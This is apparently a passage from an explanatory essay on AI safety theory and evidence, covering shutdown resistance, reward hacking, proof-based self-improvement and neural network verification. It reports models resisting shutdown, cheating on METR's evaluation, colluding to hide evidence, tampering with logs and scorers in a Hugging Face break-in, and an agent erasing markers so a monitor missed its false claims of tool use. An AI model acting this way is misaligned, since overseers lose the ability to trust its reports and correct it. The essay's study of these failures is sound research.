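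An experiment on shutdown would have to test these assumptions as well as the conclusion. Suppose a language model disables a shutdown script while working on a task. It may have a goal that shutdown would frustrate, or its instructions may not have made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing. An experimenter can state the priority explicitly and rerun the test. If the model then lets itself be shut down, unclear instructions are the better explanation. If it still resists, the result resembles the theorem's conclusion, but training may have taught the model to overcome anything that interrupts a task. Testing the fraction n/(n + 1) would require many agents with different learned goals.

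### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In one small test environment that Thorstad describes, an agent lost reward for each unwatered tomato it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Of these examples, this one comes closest to confirming the delusion-box result, because the agent changed its observations instead of the world. But it doesn't show that the agent wanted reward. In such a small environment, the agent can come across the bucket by chance, and training then reinforces using it. Turner's account predicts the same behaviour.

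In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

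METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
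| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks of equal length, solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester discards the cheating attempts. The tasks are then longer than, shorter than or exactly at the model's 50% horizon, respectively. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

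METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

The cheating resembles the behavior described in the reward-tampering results, since the model sought a passing result without doing the work, but it doesn't confirm those results. METR was testing a finished model, so there was no training reward to control, and the model may have carried over habits that had earned reward during training. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The cheating does weaken the reassurance that Thorstad drew from GPT-4o's answer, because the model sometimes used strategies that the task had ruled out.

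METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because OpenAI, which had reported its own incidents to METR, would probably also have noticed something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But those incidents included the model trying to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection. Testing a model before release can't show which is true, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

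### The break-in at Hugging Face

Krentsel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to search for the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. The investigators, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

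About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, shared an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they found a way to cheat across the whole benchmark. They then spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

This resembles the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, in which an agent works out where its reward comes from and then intervenes there, more closely than the tomato example does. The agents studied the scorer and tried to influence its verdict. In this one setting, they also acted like Turner's reward optimizer, since they put days of effort into getting credit for tasks they hadn't done.

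Still, the incident only resembles the theoretical prediction. The argument is about an agent that plans to secure its reward far into the future, and a benchmark score isn't the reward that trained these agents. They may have learned in training that passing a test matters more than how they pass it. The number of agents also adds less evidence than the same number of independent cases would, because one agent's idea could spread to the others through the message board.

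If particular training runs taught the agents to cheat, better training might remove the behaviour. But if the cheating instead follows from planning for reward, a capable agent could rediscover it even after developers had removed every reward for cheating from its training. METR has called for independent investigations into whether such misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement-learning runs, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

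### What observed behaviour can predict

If an agent's past behaviour were enough to predict what it would do next, developers could avoid arguing about its motives. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict. They assume that the agent acts as if it chose the best decision according to a world model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees those results but not the model.

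An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because it would be worse than some alternative under every world model that fits the observations. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

Their main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments and tries to maximise recoveries. Call the treatments A and B. The training records show these results:

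| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, recover | 20% | 40% |
| High blood pressure, don't recover | 20% | 0% |
| Normal blood pressure, recover | 20% | 20% |
| Normal blood pressure, don't recover | 40% | 40% |

A hospital now wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone high blood pressure. The records still apply to the 40% who would have had high blood pressure anyway. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how either treatment works when their blood pressure is high. The overall recovery rate could be from 20% to 80% under A, and from 40% to 100% under B.

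B's advantage over A then lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. The records fit one world model in which B is better and another in which A is better, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The system isn't even weakly predictable, although the observer knows its goal and has perfect records of its training environment.

More relevant data can change this. Suppose 80% of patients in training already had high blood pressure, and those who had it and recovered made up 40% of all patients under A and 80% under B. Only the other 20% of patients now have an unknown response, so A's recovery rate is at most 60% and B's is at least 80%, and the observer can rule out A. With two treatments, the observer can rule one out when the difference in known recoveries is larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown.

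Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In the original example, the lower bound on B's advantage was −0.4. The bound falls to −0.55 if the system's world model may be slightly wrong about the training environment. It falls to −0.64 if the system pursues its own idea of health, which matches the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows that a patient is healthy. If the observer doesn't know how the system's idea of health relates to the official measure, the bound falls to −1, which excludes nothing. The bound is also −1 if the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not how.

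Some questions about the system's world model cannot be answered by observing its behaviour. Suppose patients from one group recover 70% of the time, and an observer wants to know whether the system would expect the same rate if those patients had belonged to another group. Any expected difference from −70 to +30 percentage points is consistent with the records. Because this range always includes zero, the observer can never prove that the system is knowingly unfair. The range is also too wide to show that the system is close to fair.

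The same calculation applies to safety tests. If testers watch an agent in every test, the share of observations made while nobody is watching is zero. If the agent can tell when it is being watched, these observations don't rule out any behaviour when it isn't. This example is plausible because METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. Bellot and colleagues conclude that developers need to design or infer an agent's world model, because watching its behaviour may not be enough.

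### Staying close to an imitator

Developers also try to keep trained agents predictable by penalising them for acting differently from a familiar model. Language models first learn to imitate human text. During reinforcement learning, developers then limit how far the new policy π moves from this base policy β, usually with the *KL divergence*:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/β(x)),

where the sum covers every possible output x. If the base policy gives some behaviour a probability of one in a thousand and the agent always does it, the penalty is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the base policy never does it, the penalty is infinite.

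This would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were a trusted person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can fail when the base policy only predicts what that person would do. Suppose a person never presses a dangerous button, but the imitator is uncertain and assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. An agent that also presses the button 1% of the time has a penalty of zero, even though its divergence from the real person is infinite.

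Their main theorem shows that the problem is worse for an ideal imitator that uses the universal prior. Each hypothesis about how people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E and predicts reward-maximising behaviour afterwards. No data from before E can rule the twin out, as with the threats in the Golden Handcuffs proof. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer than the original's, the agent can switch to near-optimal pursuit of reward after E and incur a total penalty of about 20 bits, however long it runs.

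The number of extra bits depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the event and the agent's goal. More training data barely helps, because there are always simple events that haven't happened yet. As the data grow, the length of the shortest description of such an event rises more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. If the agent can get nearly maximal reward only by seizing control of the reward, a loose limit on the divergence won't stop it, even if no person would ever act that way.

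Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, with Mixtral writing the student's lines. A second program scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, or pieces of text. Some training runs limited the agent's total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 nats per conversation, and others limited it to 20.

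The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. These rewards added up over a long exchange of silences. The agent used most of its allowed divergence from Mixtral near the start. After that, Mixtral also assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing added little divergence. When allowed 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

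Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7%. In longer conversations, empty replies were about as common as in shorter ones for the 10-nat agent and more common for the 20-nat agent, so behaviour can change completely even when the average penalty per token is small.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can switch to behaviour that the imitator gives a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent exploited the imitator's uncertainty about people, as in the theorem. But Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, and it may have learned that one blank line often follows another. The experiment confirms that an agent with a small budget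 can push an imitator into simple behaviour and keep it there. It doesn't test the claim that seeking maximum reward is simple enough to fit within such a budget, and the systems were too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes.

As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator. It uses the same rule as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail to keep every sufficiently probable hypothesis about the trusted person, then gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it. If three hypotheses give pressing the button probabilities of 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator uses 0%, so the agent would incur an infinite penalty for pressing it. As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, any upper limit on the agent's divergence from this imitator also holds for its divergence from the real person.

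The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. The cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time. If that sum is 100, for example, the chance of asking can be 10% or more on at most 100,000 steps. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that keeping an agent close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

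## What logic rules out

Guarantees about trained systems are weak partly because nobody has an exact description of what these systems have learned. Even with an exact description and unlimited computing power, no single test could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe, and an agent that acts only on proofs would have difficulty trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

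In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could then write another program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and halting at once if it is "runs forever". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

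In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can decide such a property, such as whether a program ever outputs the letter X, for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check.

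A faster computer doesn't help, because the contradiction arises however long the checker takes. But the proofs assume unlimited memory. A computer with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so a program that runs on it without outside input for more than 2^M steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, someone could find out whether the program stops by running it for that long, but with 300 bits this could take about 10^90 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

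### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI. For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when P halts. A test that could always tell whether a program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no control program can block all harmful programs and allow all the others.

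The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The theorem supports a much narrower claim, as two programs for the warehouse robot show.

The *speed limiter* reads the speed that a route planner requests, and sends the motors that speed or 2 m/s, whichever is lower. The full proof that it never sends more than 2 m/s is that the lower of two numbers can't exceed either of them.

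The *number searcher* searches the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on for one that isn't the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it drives the robot into the wall at full speed. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that no such number exists. Computers have confirmed this up to 4 × 10^18, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can be certain that the number searcher is safe.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this distinction between particular and arbitrary programs in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. It adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. A designer can leave out the number searcher or connect it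 to the motors through the speed limiter. The robot then stays within 2 m/s whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

A test can also reject every program that doesn't come with a proof of safety. It would accept the speed limiter and reject the number searcher, which may well be harmless. If the proofs use true axioms and the right definition of harm, this test never accepts a harmful program, so its only errors are rejections of safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people will have to tolerate some rate of error, however small, when they judge whether a machine is harmful, but their theorem allows all of these errors to be rejections of safe programs.

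Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers, but argue that this won't work for a superintelligence, which they assume can run any program and takes the state of the world as input. They think machines need this generality to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even very capable systems would have little reason to run them. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons that others can often understand.

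The assumption is also weaker than it looks. Even a robot that can run any program can't request more than 2 m/s if every command passes through the speed limiter. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is true, only some of its behaviour may be unpredictable, and a proof could cover the rest. However, limiting speed is much easier than preventing harm in general, and CSER accepts that complex programs may have consequences that nobody foresees.

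Alfonseca and colleagues used *busy beavers* to show how quickly such problems become difficult. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. When they wrote their paper, about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved whether each five-state machine halts, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Coq. People can therefore solve hard individual cases, but no single method will work for machines of every size.

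### Building systems that stop

If testing arbitrary programs is impossible, designers can start from parts already proved safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a finite set of such parts can produce infinitely many safe systems, provided the rules for combining them preserve safety.

Two methods of guaranteeing that outputs are acceptable assume that someone has written a *judge function*, which takes an input and an output and returns whether the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes. If its inputs are L bits long, a computer could run the network on all 2^L of them and check every output with the judge, but this is feasible only for very short inputs. The other method needs less computation. It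 runs the judge whenever the network is used and replaces any rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. The combined system then never gives an unacceptable output, whatever the network has learned, though it may give the default so often that it isn't useful.

Agents complicate this because they run a model in a loop, which may never end even though each pass through the model does. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss the combined effect of several outputs. For example, it might accept "move forward one metre" every time, even though twenty such moves would take a robot into a wall 15 metres away. Melo and colleagues propose counting the steps and forcing the agent into a final state when it reaches a limit. People could then, in principle, check every sequence of actions the agent might take before stopping.

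They also suggest subtracting from the agent's reward a penalty that grows over time until no reward is worth continuing for. An agent that maximises the resulting reward has a reason to stop, but a trained system may not maximise it, so the penalty doesn't guarantee that such a system will stop.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned. A robot limited to 1,000 steps can still hit a wall on step 15. The limit makes it decidable whether the robot will cause harm, but someone still has to write a judge that recognises harm and then work out the answer.

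Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, disputes the claim that stopping solves the problem. He agrees that a computer can in principle check one fixed finite system. But no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite systems, and he argues that an AI able to rewrite itself needs a guarantee that covers whatever it becomes. His theorem about self-modification applies Rice's theorem to whether a rewrite changes a program's safety status. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting safety certificate.

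This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only rewriting procedures that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. For example, a procedure might replace the robot's route planner every night but always leave the speed limiter between the planner and the motors. The robot's behaviour can then keep changing forever, and the proof that it never requests more than 2 m/s still holds.

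Gumbau Mezquita's example also fails to support his conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rewrite makes it run forever on every input except 0. No algorithm can decide whether the original program was safe, but anyone who knows that it was also knows that the new one isn't. For some other rewriting procedures, no algorithm can decide whether the new program is safe even when the original is known to be, so designers who want a lasting guarantee have to restrict how the system can rewrite itself.

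### Löb's theorem

An agent might try to meet this requirement by proving that each rewrite is safe. This is difficult when the new version will also act on proofs, because the agent then has to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

Mathematicians generally believe that whatever they can prove is true. *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits how far a formal system can prove this about itself. It states that if a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic proves □P → P, meaning "if the system can prove P, then P is true", it also proves P. A system that proved □P → P for every P would therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

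A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove even this modest statement about its own reliability.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to □S → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P". Such sentences exist because arithmetic can encode statements about proofs as statements about numbers. The argument goes as follows.

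1. If the system proves S, it also proves □S → P, because the two are equivalent.
2. If the system proves S, it can also prove □S, by checking its own proof. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
3. The theorem assumes that the system proves □P → P. Combining this with step 2 gives □S → P.
4. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S, and it can therefore prove □S.
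5. From □S and □S → P, the system proves P.

### Trusting a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies what this means for agents that build other agents. It defines a *tiling agent* as one that will approve successors much like itself, with similar goals, which can then approve successors of their own.

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller acts only after proving that an action is safe. It is evaluating a faster replacement that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The old controller can't check every future action of the replacement, because it can't predict what situations the replacement will meet. It could instead try to prove in general that the replacement's actions will be safe, on the grounds that the replacement will act only if it proves the action safe, and whatever it proves is true.

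The second step of that argument runs into the *Löbian obstacle*. For every possible action, the old controller would have to prove "if there is a proof that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every action is safe, including driving into the wall. If its axioms are consistent and some actions are dangerous, it can't make the argument, so it can't approve the replacement on these grounds.

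One way to let an agent trust its successor's proofs is to have each successor reason in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust the proofs of a successor that uses T₉₉, which can trust one that uses T₉₈. But after 100 generations the successor uses T₀, and this method provides no further successor.

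*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, describes two of their constructions that avoid this decline. Each produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none reasons less powerfully than some level fixed at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said these methods only partly addressed the puzzle of how an agent can coherently trust its own reasoning.

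A designer can also avoid the problem by letting the new controller search for proofs but not act. The old controller checks each proof before acting on it. Checking a proof that a particular action is safe establishes that the action is safe, so the old controller doesn't have to assume that everything the new one proves is true. However, the old controller has to remain in charge of every action. Another option is to prevent the agent from ever rewriting part of the code.

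*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects to agents of this kind for a different reason. It argues that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because they depend on assumed probabilities. The logical obstacle would remain even without this uncertainty, since the old controller could know everything about its world and still be unable to prove that the new controller's proofs are sound.

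The obstacle also doesn't prevent systems from improving themselves. A trained system that doesn't require proof can build a successor if it has the skill, but it will have no guarantee that the successor shares its goals.

Standard theories of knowledge have a similar problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics widely used to model rational agents become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs. Many of these logics include the rule "if the agent knows P, then P is true", which has the same form as □P → P. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction.

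Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Each searches through proofs up to length k, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate when k is large enough. If there is a short enough proof that they both cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates, so the statement "both cooperate" follows from its own provability. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives this argument and proves the limited version under a weaker assumption about how long the system takes to verify a proof.

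The two programs make the statement true by acting on its proof, but a controller can't make a dangerous action safe by proving that it is safe.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent he designed in 2003 that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its knowledge of its environment and the utility it should maximise. According to Schmidhuber's short account in *2006* (2007), the searcher systematically produces proofs, each paired with a program. When it finds a proof that running the paired program will increase utility, the machine runs that program to rewrite its code. The program can rewrite any part of the code, including the searcher.

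Suppose the warehouse robot delivers 8 parcels an hour and has 100 hours left. The searcher finds a rewrite that raises this to 9 an hour but deletes the searcher, for a total of 900 parcels. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite that delivers 12 an hour within ten hours, waiting would yield at least 10 × 8 + 90 × 12 = 1,160. The machine therefore has to prove that switching now is better than searching for an alternative, not just that the rewrite beats the present program, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

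As with the braking proof, this guarantee holds only if the axioms are true. The machine also misses any improvement it can't prove useful. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* says that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. That may be right for provable improvements, but people often adopt improvements because they work in tests. The Löbian obstacle also seems to apply when a rewrite includes a new searcher, since the machine then has to predict the effects of rewrites it hasn't seen.

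Orseau told Muehlhauser that he thought the Gödel machine was a very nice design, but that Schmidhuber hadn't formalised it enough for anyone to tell whether and how it would really work. He also objected that searching for proofs takes too much computation. He compared the Gödel machine with Levin search, an already barely practical method that tries out programs until one produces the desired output. Levin search can run each candidate quickly, while the Gödel machine has to search for a proof about each one. Orseau estimated very roughly that this raises the computation required from exponential to double-exponential. For a problem of size 20, that would be the difference between 2^20, or about a million, and 2^(2^20), a number with more than 300,000 digits.

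Proving that a change will bring an improvement at some unknown future step is harder still. Orseau suggested allowing only proofs that simulate the future up to a fixed horizon, since these always finish. But he noted that a machine that did this would start to look like an approximation of AIXI.

### Replacing proofs with tests

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code like the original Gödel machine but doesn't require a proof that each change helps. It starts with one coding agent, a language model together with code that lets it read and edit files. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. The system saves working versions in an archive and picks agents from it to modify next. It keeps some weaker versions too, because they may lead to better ones later.

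The system's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The language model stayed the same, so these gains came from changes to the surrounding code, such as better tools for editing files. The original Gödel machine has no comparable results because nobody has found a practical way to run its proof search.

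Without a proof, a higher score may not mean a better agent. On a test of 200 tasks, the score of an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a gain of two points could easily be luck. The agent may also do worse on tasks outside the test, and a coding benchmark doesn't measure whether a rewrite is safe. Zhang and colleagues relied on isolated test environments and human oversight for safety.

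The researchers also saw an agent exploit the test used to score it. Some versions falsely claimed to have used tools, for example to run tests on their code. The researchers asked the system to reduce this fault and scored it with a program that looked for certain markers in the agents' output. One agent scored well by removing the markers, so the program could no longer detect the fault.

A test of present ability can also mislead about future improvement. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score doesn't match its potential to produce better agents. Suppose one agent scores 50% but none of its descendants exceeds 52%, while another scores 40% and has descendants that reach 60%. Choosing by score alone favours the first. They therefore propose a measure based on the *clade*, biology's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This is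 closer to Schmidhuber's original criterion, which takes later rewrites into account, but it replaces his proof about the future with an estimate from descendants the system has already tested.

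## Verifying a system that has been built

Zhang and colleagues measured how well each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine performed, but they had no proofs about any of them. Proofs about existing systems are most feasible when the claim depends mainly on things engineers can read exactly, such as the weights of a small neural network or the source code of a program, and harder when the claim extends to the outside world.

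### Bounding what a network can output

A test runs a network on one input at a time. A *network verifier* is a program that takes a whole set of inputs and calculates limits that the network's outputs can't exceed.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a tiny network that turns a sensor reading x, between −1 and 1, into a speed in metres per second. It has two neurons, which both use the ReLU function. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0:

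h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), speed = h₁ − 2h₂.

The designer wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.6 m/s.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Since x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The speed is therefore at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. This bound is true but too weak, because it combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, and no single reading produces both.

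A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. On this range, h₁ is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never below the line k(x − 0.5), for any slope k from 0 to 1. If k is 1/4, then

speed ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2 × (x − 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

A slope of 0 gives a limit of 1 and a slope of 1 gives a limit of 3, but even the best slope isn't enough to prove the specification.

The verifier can then split the problem in two. If x is 0 or less, both neurons output 0, so the speed is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, h₁ is exactly x, and a slope of 1/2 gives speed ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Together, the two cases prove that the speed never exceeds 0.5 m/s for any of the infinitely many possible readings. If the limit had been 0.4 m/s, the verifier could have returned a counterexample, since a reading of 0.5 gives a speed of 0.5.

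Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks. Each split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons that might be on or off give up to 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers depend on bounds good enough to settle most of these cases many at a time.

The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed its large table of advice into 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks, which score each possible piece of advice, with lower scores being better. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold when another aircraft is far away and much slower. The proof covers the network's advice but not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

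The annual neural network verification competition still included ACAS Xu among its benchmarks in July 2026, when eleven teams entered (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams entered the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds, automatic adjustment of their slopes, and splitting, much as in the example above.

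A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when two tools give different answers, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it.

A typical problem consists of an image classifier, one image and a limit ε on how much each pixel may change. A proof shows that no change within the limit alters the classification. It doesn't show that the classification was right, and it doesn't apply to other images. A specification format introduced in 2026 can also describe properties that involve more than one network.

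Rounding causes a further problem, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. Suppose the specification requires an output below 0.5, and a tool submits an input as a counterexample, but the competition's reference software calculates an output of 0.49995. The tool might have found a real violation that rounding hides, or there might be none. Ladner and colleagues give full points for a result within 0.0001 of a violation, but don't let it overturn another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases still depends on the software that runs the network.

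Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, considers rounding a serious objection to proofs about AI models. He also argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Steve Omohundro, who has campaigned for provably safe AI, agrees that bounding methods probably won't be practical for today's large transformers. He said so in a comment on Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

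### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

A network verifier can bound a network's outputs without an explanation of how the network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by supplying such an explanation in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They drew it from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that networks learn.

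Researchers trained small transformers to read a list of numbers and output the largest. If there are 64 possible numbers and the list has four places, they can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists. With 20 places, there would be about 10^36 lists, which is too many to test.

An explanation can cover many lists at once. Suppose a network gives each number n in a list of four a weight of 3ⁿ, and outputs any number that has more than half of the total weight. If the largest number exceeds each of the others by at least 2, each of the others has at most a ninth of its weight. The largest then has at least 1/(1 + 3/9), or 75%, of the total, so the network correctly outputs it. With numbers from 0 to 63, such lists make up about 90.9% of all lists, which proves that the network's accuracy is at least 90.9%.

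The true accuracy is higher. For example, the network gets the list 7, 6, 5, 1 right because the 7 holds about 69% of the weight. The argument doesn't cover this list, since 6 is too close to 7. A proof that covers this list has to distinguish more cases and takes longer to check.

Gross and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their trained networks. They devised 102 proof strategies and checked that the proofs carried over to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main difficulty was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network's weights that have no pattern to exploit. A proof that allows for the worst case at every stage can give a bound too weak to use.

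In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. For 45% of the networks they trained, they proved an accuracy of at least 95%, in 30% of the time it would take to check every input. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful bound on accuracy. Attempting a proof can therefore show that a convincing explanation is incomplete.

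Both tasks have an exact right answer for every input. To prove that a language model gives good advice, someone would first have to define good advice.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using interpretability to turn what a network has learned into verified code, which would run in place of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are better than other methods at learning but have no special advantage once training is over. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, verified code will replace networks in some tasks, and people will need another way to control the networks that remain.

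### What a verified program guarantees

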